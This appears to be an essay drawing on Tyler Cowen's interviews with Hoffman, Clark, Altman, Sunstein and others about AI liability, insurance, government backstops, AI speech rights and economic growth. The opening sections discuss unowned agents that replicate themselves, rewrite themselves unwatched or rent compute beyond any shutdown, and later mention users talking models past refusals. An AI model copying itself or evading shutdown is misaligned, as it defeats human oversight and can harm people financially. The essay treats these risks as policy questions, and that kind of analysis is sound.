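Cowen and Hoffman discussed an agent released as a gift to the world that proofreads for anyone free of charge. Hoffman expected one of the earliest regulations to require that a person provisionally own and govern every AI, much as companies must have owners and directors. Cowen kept raising cases that this would leave unresolved, such as when the owner dies without a will, the company goes bankrupt, or the bot "comes from Estonia" and nobody can trace it. He expected unowned bots to multiply "for Darwinian reasons", since those that copy themselves will become common whether or not anyone approves. He would rather legalise them and tax their income, because a bot that pays no tax undercuts a worker who may pay 40%.

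Hoffman conceded that unowned agents were technically possible. He said that ten years earlier he could have set up a bot that paid its server fees in cryptocurrency and wrote praise of him forever. But he would give such bots no legal rights, and he said of any bot that rewrote itself with nobody watching, "We should go capture it or kill it today."

Cowen later put to Clark a version of the question in which a philanthropist had built the agent, disowned it and sent it to a country with little law. In this version, 98% of what the agent did helped people, and Cowen asked whether someone harmed by the rest could sue it. Clark recalled an old IBM maxim that a computer cannot be accountable for a decision, and admitted to "dodging your question because I don't have an answer".

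Cowen's own answer was that agents should have a separate body of law, perhaps written by AIs, so that nobody can sue Anthropic in 30 years over a stray agent remotely descended from one of its models. An independent agent would have to be "either somewhat capitalized, or it gets hunted down and shut off". Without capital, an agent could not compensate people who sued it for harm. The risk of losing that capital would also give the agent's designer a reason to make it careful.

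Clark suggested controlling the resources that agents use, which he called "the ultimate disincentive", though he worried that some agents might be moral patients. This has an advantage over Hoffman's rule and Cowen's, because an agent can run without an owner or a bank balance but not without computers, which somebody has to supply.

In his last version of the scenario, Cowen asked Altman to suppose that the agent rents its computing from "a semi-rogue nation", so that nobody can simply turn it off. Altman had already said that most systems need no oversight, but that an agent does if there is a serious chance it could copy itself across the internet and empty bank accounts. He responded by asking what governments do when people behave this way today. Cowen mentioned North Korea's cyberattacks and said there was not much anyone could do about them. Altman thought the world should urgently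 solve that problem for human attackers, because AI would be "a worse version" of it. Cowen added that defenders would have better AI too.

Cowen's proposal is open to the same objections he raised to Hoffman's rule. If the authorities can't trace an encrypted agent to its owner, they can't inspect its capital either, and they may not be able to shut it off. The capital rule would work best on agents whose makers want to obey the law, and those makers would probably have accepted Hoffman's rule as well.

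Altman's threshold now exists in a limited form. OpenAI classed Astra at its "critical" level for cyber capability, the first model to get that label, and says this level calls for stronger safeguards before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the Trump administration also reviewed Astra in advance, under a voluntary framework that it does not plan to publish. Both arrangements rely on a cooperative company that knows what it has built. Cowen's puzzle has no such company, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face did have an owner.

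### Who pays for the damage

Most harm will come from systems whose makers are easy to find. Cowen pointed out to Hoffman that if someone used Google to learn how to build a bomb and then killed people with it, nobody could sue Google. He asked what the rule should be for language models.

Hoffman proposed dividing responsibility between a model's maker and its users with a large test set of dangerous requests that the model should refuse. The maker would be liable if the model helped with a request in the set, and the user would be responsible for any other request. He accepted that users would find ways around refusals, such as by claiming to miss a grandmother's bedtime stories about explosives, and compared this to the arms race in computer security.

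Cowen also raised a more ordinary case, in which a model books a non-refundable holiday in Hawaii that the user didn't want. Hoffman said the developer should pay if the model booked without confirming, but a user who confirmed in confusion should bear the loss, as they would after pressing any submit button. In general, he thought developers should be liable where they are much better placed than users to prevent the harm, a principle legal scholars call the cheapest-cost-avoider rule.

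With the test set, a company would know in advance what it had to prevent. But it would have little legal reason to look for dangers that aren't on the list, and new technology tends to produce those. A stranger injured by an unlisted danger could sue only the user, who may have no money. Much would therefore depend on who writes the test set and how often they update it. Hoffman did not say who should write it, but when Cowen asked which agency should regulate the new models, Hoffman chose the Commerce Department and mentioned NIST, its standards institute.

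Clark put more faith in customers. Cowen cited his former colleague Vernon Smith's argument that a market with about six competitors behaves almost like perfect competition, and asked how any AI company could then afford to be more ethical than its rivals. Clark answered that AI firms had been like carmakers selling to teenagers, who ask "How fast is it? And can I get it in red?" They were now beginning to sell to businesses that run fleets and ask about seat belts and accident rates. Cowen suggested that this pressure would work through the price of insurance, and Clark agreed that insurance would help.

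But insurers base their premiums on what their customers might have to pay. If courts rarely make AI companies or their customers pay, insurance is cheap and being safer saves them little. Clark's mechanism therefore depends on clear liability law. When Cowen asked how that law should change, Clark said he had thought less about liability than about what companies should disclose. Cowen doubted that disclosure would do much, since people know a lot about global warming and mostly keep eating meat. Clark replied that measurements of carbon dioxide had helped move large amounts of capital.

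The insurance market that Clark and Cowen had in mind shows early signs of forming. Trout (2026) wrote in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that major insurers have begun to see AI-related losses and that some now exclude AI from their ordinary policies, which leaves room for specialist insurers and start-ups. Trout works for one of the companies in this market, though he finished the research before joining. These exclusions could support Clark's argument, because a business that has to buy AI cover separately can see what an unsafe system costs. They could also leave some businesses without cover.

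### The insurer of last resort

Cowen asked Altman about losses too big for any private insurer. He said the federal government insures nuclear power plants because people are nervous about them, even if they are quite safe, and wondered whether AI companies would end up the same way. (In the US, plant owners must in fact buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and the law caps what they owe beyond it.) Altman replied that once something is big enough, "the federal government is kind of the insurer of last resort", as in past financial crises. He expected the same for AI, given its likely economic impact, but did not want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies. Cowen said the government would inevitably be the insurer of last resort, but he worried about it becoming the insurer of first resort.

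They recorded the episode on 17 October 2025, and it came out on 5 November, the day OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* event that she expected a federal "backstop" for the financing of the company's data centres. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* discussed the two remarks together and said an average listener might hear several OpenAI executives asking for a guarantee. That was unfair to Altman, who had spoken nearly three weeks earlier, in reply to a question about nuclear insurance. Still, he had chosen to mention financial crises, when governments did rescue companies from bad investments.

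Friar said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Altman clarified on 6 November: "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for semiconductor factories. According to CIOL, he also said that OpenAI should fail if it makes bad business decisions, and that others would carry on, while the government's role as last resort is for catastrophes such as a nation-scale cyberattack driven by AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and officials told Bloomberg Law that the idea was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

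This agrees with what Altman told Cowen, but less well with what his company had requested. In a letter to the White House published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited a request OpenAI sent on 27 October. By her account, OpenAI wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to use the Defense Production Act for grants or loan guarantees that could support them. Warren is a critic, and a tax credit is not a guarantee. But the request concerned ordinary investment rather than a catastrophe, and OpenAI sent it ten days after Altman agreed with Cowen that the government should not be the first to pay.

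### Agreements between countries

A cyberattack on that scale would cross borders, but Cowen predicted no meaningful international agreement on "the hard parts of AI", and Clark gave this "ninety percent agreement". His exception was a deal like those against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China might each keep developing a dangerous capability in private while agreeing to keep it from everyone else. They would check on each other and punish breaches with tariffs or export controls. Clark doubted that rivals would accept mutual inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Altman has been more hopeful, at least in a remark Zvi quotes in *AI #156 Part 2*, where he says the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate on AI.

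As evidence, Cowen said that even NAFTA, the North American trade agreement he called "one of the easiest", had not lasted. But the failure of a trade agreement between friendly countries doesn't rule out an arms agreement between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War, because each gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries. Clark's exception follows the same logic and has the same limit, since it would leave the two strongest AI powers free to build what they liked.

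### Three added words

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also constrains American regulators. Cowen asked Hoffman, who had just published *Impromptu* with GPT-4 as co-author, whether the Constitution protected such a book. Hoffman said that it protected him, but that GPT-4 had no rights of its own. Cowen then imagined a company that pays obedient people a quarter each to approve whatever a model writes, add three words and become co-authors. He asked whether this wouldn't, in practice, give AI free speech. Hoffman answered that anyone can already pay a person to say something, and that this gives no rights to the person or machine that wrote the words.

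Two years later Cowen tried the puzzle on Sunstein, who began with household appliances. A toaster has no right to free speech, even if it can announce that the toast is ready, and neither does ChatGPT. The people around it do have rights:

- Listeners have a right to receive information. If the government forbade people to ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about Israel, it would violate the rights of the people asking.
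- Producers have rights, as film-makers do. A projector has none, but a government that suppresses the film still has to answer to the people who made it.
- Speakers who use AI keep their own rights. A presidential candidate's speech has full protection even if a model wrote most of it.

Sunstein cited a case on the rights of listeners, involving a foreign communist whom Americans had invited to speak. He appears to have meant *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court acknowledged the hosts' interest in hearing the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel but still let the government keep him out.

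Sunstein thought that whether the government may restrict AI speech depends largely on what the speech is and why the government wants to restrict it. Rules that single out a subject or a viewpoint are presumptively invalid. A ban on using Grok between one and five in the morning would be content-neutral, but the government would still need a reason for it, and he couldn't think of one. Fraud, criminal conspiracy, false advertising and some libel have no protection, whether a person or an AI writes them. (When Sunstein tested a model, it refused to write a libel but produced "a really good advertisement" claiming that aspirin could prevent cancer.) A public university may ban papers written with AI, because preventing plagiarism is an adequate reason, but it may not ban criticism of Israel in them. When Cowen asked about openly published AI code, Sunstein thought the government could probably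 restrict it to stop a massive threat to national security, if nothing else would work, but not to help a competitor.

Cowen then changed the puzzle by adding an employee who slightly alters each answer a second before the user sees it. Sunstein again asked what the speech was and why anyone wanted to regulate it. On his account, the employee makes little difference. A fraudulent advertisement is still fraudulent after a person adds three words, and an accurate answer about Israel was already protected because somebody wanted to read it. The same reasoning would cover a pamphlet by one of Cowen's unowned agents. The pamphlet would have no author or producer with rights to assert, but its readers could still object if the government tried to suppress it.

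## Economic growth, work and daily life

Cowen wanted AI to advance quickly, but he told Clark in March 2025 that he expected it to boost economic growth only modestly. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he put average US growth in recent years at 2.2% a year and asked what the rate would be in ten years. Clark's low case was 3% and his high case was 5%. Cowen's best estimate was that AI would add half a percentage point, and his upper bound was 5%. He said he heard forecasts of 20% and 30% "all the time" and found them absurd.

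These numbers are further apart than they look, because growth compounds. If each rate held for ten years, output would multiply as follows:

| Annual growth | Whose figure | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Cowen's recent average | × 1.24 |
| 2.7% | Cowen's best estimate with AI | × 1.31 |
| 3% | Clark's low case | × 1.34 |
| 5% | Clark's high case and Cowen's upper bound | × 1.63 |
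| 30% | The forecasts Cowen called absurd | × 13.8 |

Cowen's extra half a percentage point of annual growth would leave the country about 5% richer after a decade than it would otherwise be. That is worth well over a trillion dollars a year, but few people would notice the difference from one year to the next. At 30% annual growth, the economy would double roughly every two years and eight months.

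### A fast sector in a slow economy

Clark expected AI to create a very fast-growing part of the economy that starts out small, while large parts such as healthcare grow slowly and are slow to adopt anything new. If the fast part is 5% of the economy and grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 2%, total growth is 3.4%, near the bottom of Clark's range. But if both rates hold for ten years, the fast part becomes 37% of output and total growth passes 12%. Growth would therefore stay within Clark's upper limit of 5% only if something else held the fast part back. It might slow down as it gets bigger, or its products might become so cheap that people never spend much of their income on them.

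Clark said the main way his forecast could be wrong was if AI could expand physical production at a surprisingly high compounding rate, for instance by automating and building factories. He doubted it, because whenever AI researchers had tried to move from the digital world to the real one, they had met "10,000 problems that they thought were paper cuts" but that together were fatal. Self-driving cars had looked very promising, then took years of hard work to spread. He had just read a paper on robot hands whose best success rate was 60%, and said he would not buy a robot butler that might drop his baby.

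He put the chance that AI would have no effect on growth below 1%, because it was already so useful for writing code. He thought only a war over Taiwan, or regulation as strict as that on nuclear power, could prevent any effect.

Clark also warned Cowen that his own habit of underestimating AI might apply to these growth rates too. AI's abilities had surprised him again by June 2026, when he told Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that he had not expected AI to have "functionally automated all of coding by now", according to the transcript by The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. But his growth forecast depends more on how fast businesses adopt AI, and his view of that has barely changed. In September he said the technology would get "really, really good" but enter the economy more slowly than people think, according to an NPR story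 carried by Michigan Public (2026).

### Growth so far

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is within Clark's range, but quarterly figures vary widely. Growth was 2.2% in the second quarter and 2.5% in the first, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). It was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, as Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The four quarters average 2.3%, almost exactly the rate Cowen took as normal before any boost from AI.

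Brown attributes part of the strong third quarter to business investment in the AI build-out and in software. This differs from the effect Cowen and Clark were mostly discussing, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs ever raises productivity.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has tried to estimate the productivity effect directly. His team estimated how much time Claude saves people on each task, then added up the savings, weighted by each task's importance in the economy. He said on *Odd Lots* that, by this estimate, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if today's uses take ten years to spread. Added to Cowen's 2.2%, that would put growth at about 4%, in the middle of Clark's range and well above Cowen's best estimate. McCrory called the evidence in official statistics only "suggestive", and noted that total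 factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, suggested the opposite.

Forecasts of the kind Cowen found absurd are still being made. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a project that Clark helped direct, sets out three scenarios for 2030. AI raises GDP above what it would otherwise be by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the middle one and 32.4% in the extreme one, in which growth reaches 15% a year. Clark had told Cowen that very fast growth would have to come through factories and other physical production, but the extreme scenario has no highly capable robots. It relies on AI that improves itself and on firms that quickly hand over nearly all knowledge work to AI. Anthropic does not say which scenario is most likely, and some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme one was better treated as a thought experiment.

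The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas have dismissed the idea of double-digit growth within a decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that Moll thinks AI insiders extrapolate from their own part of the economy to the whole of it. Clark is an insider who deliberately avoided doing this.

### How fast people take it up

In October 2025 Altman told Cowen that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and guessed that "maybe 30%" would do so a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of the world. That is a large increase in about a year, but the shortfall from Altman's guess fits Clark's view that AI spreads more slowly than its makers expect.

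Altman had given another example of this. He said he dreaded the daily volume of messages on Slack, the office chat program, and thought AI agents could settle most of them among themselves. Yet OpenAI was "very far" from having such a system, because nobody there had tried to build it. He said people get stuck in their ways, and much else was going well.

Cowen and Clark disagreed about who would be slowest to adopt AI. Cowen guessed the non-military parts of the US government, which sometimes still run software from the 1960s. Clark thought voters' demand for change might move government faster than Cowen expected, and that big, established companies could resist more. Nolan partly supports Clark on companies. According to the payments firm Ramp, business adoption was 56.1% in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points in a month, and large firms have struggled to fit AI into complicated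 organisations.

In *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI (Ep. 183)*, Cowen asked what share of Americans would take an "Amish kind of approach" and refuse to use the new models. Hoffman guessed 20% or 25% at first, shrinking to 5%. He gave no date, and usage figures can't show whether he was right, because many people who don't use AI have never decided against it.

### Manager nerds

When Cowen asked whether the age of the nerds was over in Silicon Valley, Clark predicted "the era of the manager nerds", who would direct fleets of AI agents the way other managers direct staff. He said start-ups with many coding agents and very few employees were already appearing. He thought humanities graduates like himself might rise in status too, while "being given impossible problems" such as what to do about unemployment caused by technology.

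Anthropic now works much as Clark described. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Clark said on *Odd Lots* that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as in 2021–2024 and that some colleagues no longer program at all. The volume of code broke the system that merges new work into the company's software, and engineers had to fix it. A safety researcher can set nine AI agents to work on different ideas, but the agents tend to do formulaic research unless someone directs them well. Clark had planned to hire engineers and legal scholars for a new team on AI and the rule of law, but he hired only the scholars because Claude could do enough of the engineering.

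In February 2024, Cowen asked the investor Peter Thiel whether people who live by words were "just toast". Thiel answered that AI looked "much worse for the math people than the word people". He had heard that models would solve all the US Math Olympiad problems within three to five years. He thought society used mathematics as a test for everything, even for future surgeons. He expected this to end, just as computers had ended his own belief in testing everyone on chess.

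Within three years, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far harder than any olympiad problem. It is less clear that mathematicians have lost out as a result. On *Odd Lots*, Clark gave the example of Terence Tao, one of the most famous living mathematicians, who now does mathematics with AI systems. Hoffman also pointed out to Cowen that people watch human chess players more than ever, which makes chess an awkward precedent for Thiel.

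### An AI chief executive

Altman told Cowen it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Cowen assumed he meant an AI running parts of the company, perhaps the finance department, but Altman meant all of it. He asks himself what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and uses the answers to plan the organisation. Cowen objected that a chief executive's public role keeps growing, so Altman offered to keep that role and let the AI make the decisions.

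Cowen also asked when AIs would do 85% of the work of running one significant division. Altman said "some small single-digit number of years". The nearest available measure is Anthropic's estimate, in a September 2026 post, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The increase makes Altman's forecast look reasonable. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, people supervised the work, and running a division also involves hiring, budgets and disputes with other divisions.

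Cowen expected that in about two and a half years, by April 2028, there would be billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AIs. He had once thought it would take one year, but had grown more pessimistic "about the humans". Altman agreed, and thought the AI would be ready sooner. He said people trust other people more than they trust an AI, even when they shouldn't.

### Protecting half of all jobs

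Cowen asked Clark how likely laws like those in medicine and the legal profession were to protect half of today's jobs from AI. Clark saw a high chance of a political movement to freeze jobs "in bureaucratic amber", and thought it might not help people over the decades.

Cowen defended the idea, saying that AI would do the hard work, society would be rich enough to afford the arrangement, and people would still have somewhere to go in the morning. He compared it to a generous welfare state, which may be inefficient but persuades voters to accept free trade. Clark objected that people want their work to mean something, and he wasn't confident that a government could pick jobs that would. Cowen replied that academia had already solved this problem. Most research goes unread, he said, but professors take great pride in it. Clark saw "angst and nihilism" in academia, even among high achievers.

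Academia is a weaker example than Cowen suggests. A professor can believe that an unread paper matters or will be read one day. Someone whose job exists only because the law keeps out a better machine would find it harder to believe that their work matters. Protection on this scale would also slow AI adoption in much of the economy, reducing the growth meant to pay for it.

A year later Clark suggested something closer to Cowen's bargain. He told Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, that if AI destroyed jobs in one part of the economy and made a lot of money in another, governments could create jobs in teaching and nursing and subsidise the wages. His suggestion differs from Cowen's bargain in that many people already want more human teachers and nurses. Clark also disagreed with his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has warned of unemployment of up to 20% within as little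 as five years. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that McCrory, too, had not yet seen the disruption Amodei predicts.

### Rent, food and doctors

Cowen suspected that people might come to think of AI as expensive. He thought it would be hard for AI to make housing cheaper, because land is limited and the law restricts building. Altman questioned the point about land but also saw no direct way for AI to lower home prices soon. He bet that food prices would fall and said he would be "very disappointed" if they weren't down in a decade. He did not say whether he meant shop prices or prices relative to wages. The difference matters a good deal when consumer prices are rising by 3.8% a year, as they were in October 2026 according to Brown.

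Cowen and Altman disagreed about healthcare spending. Cowen expected Americans to spend far more and get a lot for it, perhaps living to 98 and paying for treatment throughout. Altman thought spending would fall, because cures and cheap treatments would replace expensive care for chronic disease that "doesn't even work that well". Both could be right about what medicine will achieve, since a cheap cure lowers the cost of treating one disease but lets the patient live long enough to need treatment for another.

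Clark had described another obstacle to cheaper care. When his baby bumps her head, he asks Claude about it while dialling the advice nurse. But he can't hand Claude's assessment to Kaiser Permanente, his healthcare provider, and has to go through a person to get anything prescribed. He expected some of the strongest legal obstacles to AI to be in healthcare, especially in the rules on personal data. Until those rules change, the provider still has to pay the nurse, even if patients get free advice from a chatbot.

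### Talking toys and unread feeds

Cowen asked Clark how many parents would buy an "AI teddy bear". Clark, whose child was almost two, was annoyed that he couldn't buy one yet. He wanted a toy bunny that could chat while he put the dishes away, and thought most parents would want such "occasional entertainment". Cowen said this depended heavily on the word "occasional", and asked what Clark would do if the child preferred the bunny to her friends and wanted to stay at home. Clark said he would arrange more time with friends and keep the bunny, but ration it like television, which his family allows on planes and during illness.

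They also discussed whether the toy should report what a child says to it. Clark said his baby camera had made him interfere less, because he could see when a crying child was about to fall back asleep. But he thought children would need some unmonitored space, since people change what they say when they know someone is listening.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is much more worried about artificial friends. In *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media (Ep. 209)*, recorded in February 2024, he predicted that companies would sell children artificial companions that never require them to adjust to anybody, and called this "a complete disaster for human development". Cowen thought that was too strong a claim about something that hadn't happened yet.

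Cowen began by asking Haidt why AI wouldn't soon solve the screen-time problem. He suggested that an agent could read a teenager's feeds and messages and deliver a digest, perhaps through earbuds, which might cut screen time by half or two-thirds within two or three years. Haidt answered that screens matter mainly because of what they displace. He said children need hours of unsupervised play, in which they make rules, quarrel and make up, and he did not believe AI would send them back to it.

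Cowen asked why unhappy teenagers wouldn't use the new tools anyway. Haidt said they were caught in a collective trap. He described a study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in which students wanted about $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram on their own, but most would have paid to have everyone at their school give it up together. A digest of friends' posts does little for a teenager in that position, because someone who never posts or replies is still left out.

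Cowen's idea also has a commercial problem, which he had raised with Hoffman in 2023. If AI reads Twitter for everyone, nobody sees the advertisements. Companies that depend on advertising have little reason to build an assistant that keeps users away from the companies' feeds. AI also gives people more to look at, and Altman told Cowen in 2025 that users liked watching one another's AI-generated videos.

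Governments have tried to break the trap by law. Australia has banned social media for children under 16, and France and Malaysia have passed their own bans, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026). Haidt has since turned his attention to AI that does children's schoolwork. He argued in a World Economic Forum podcast that children "have to do hard things thousands of times", while AI offers to read the book and write the paper for them.
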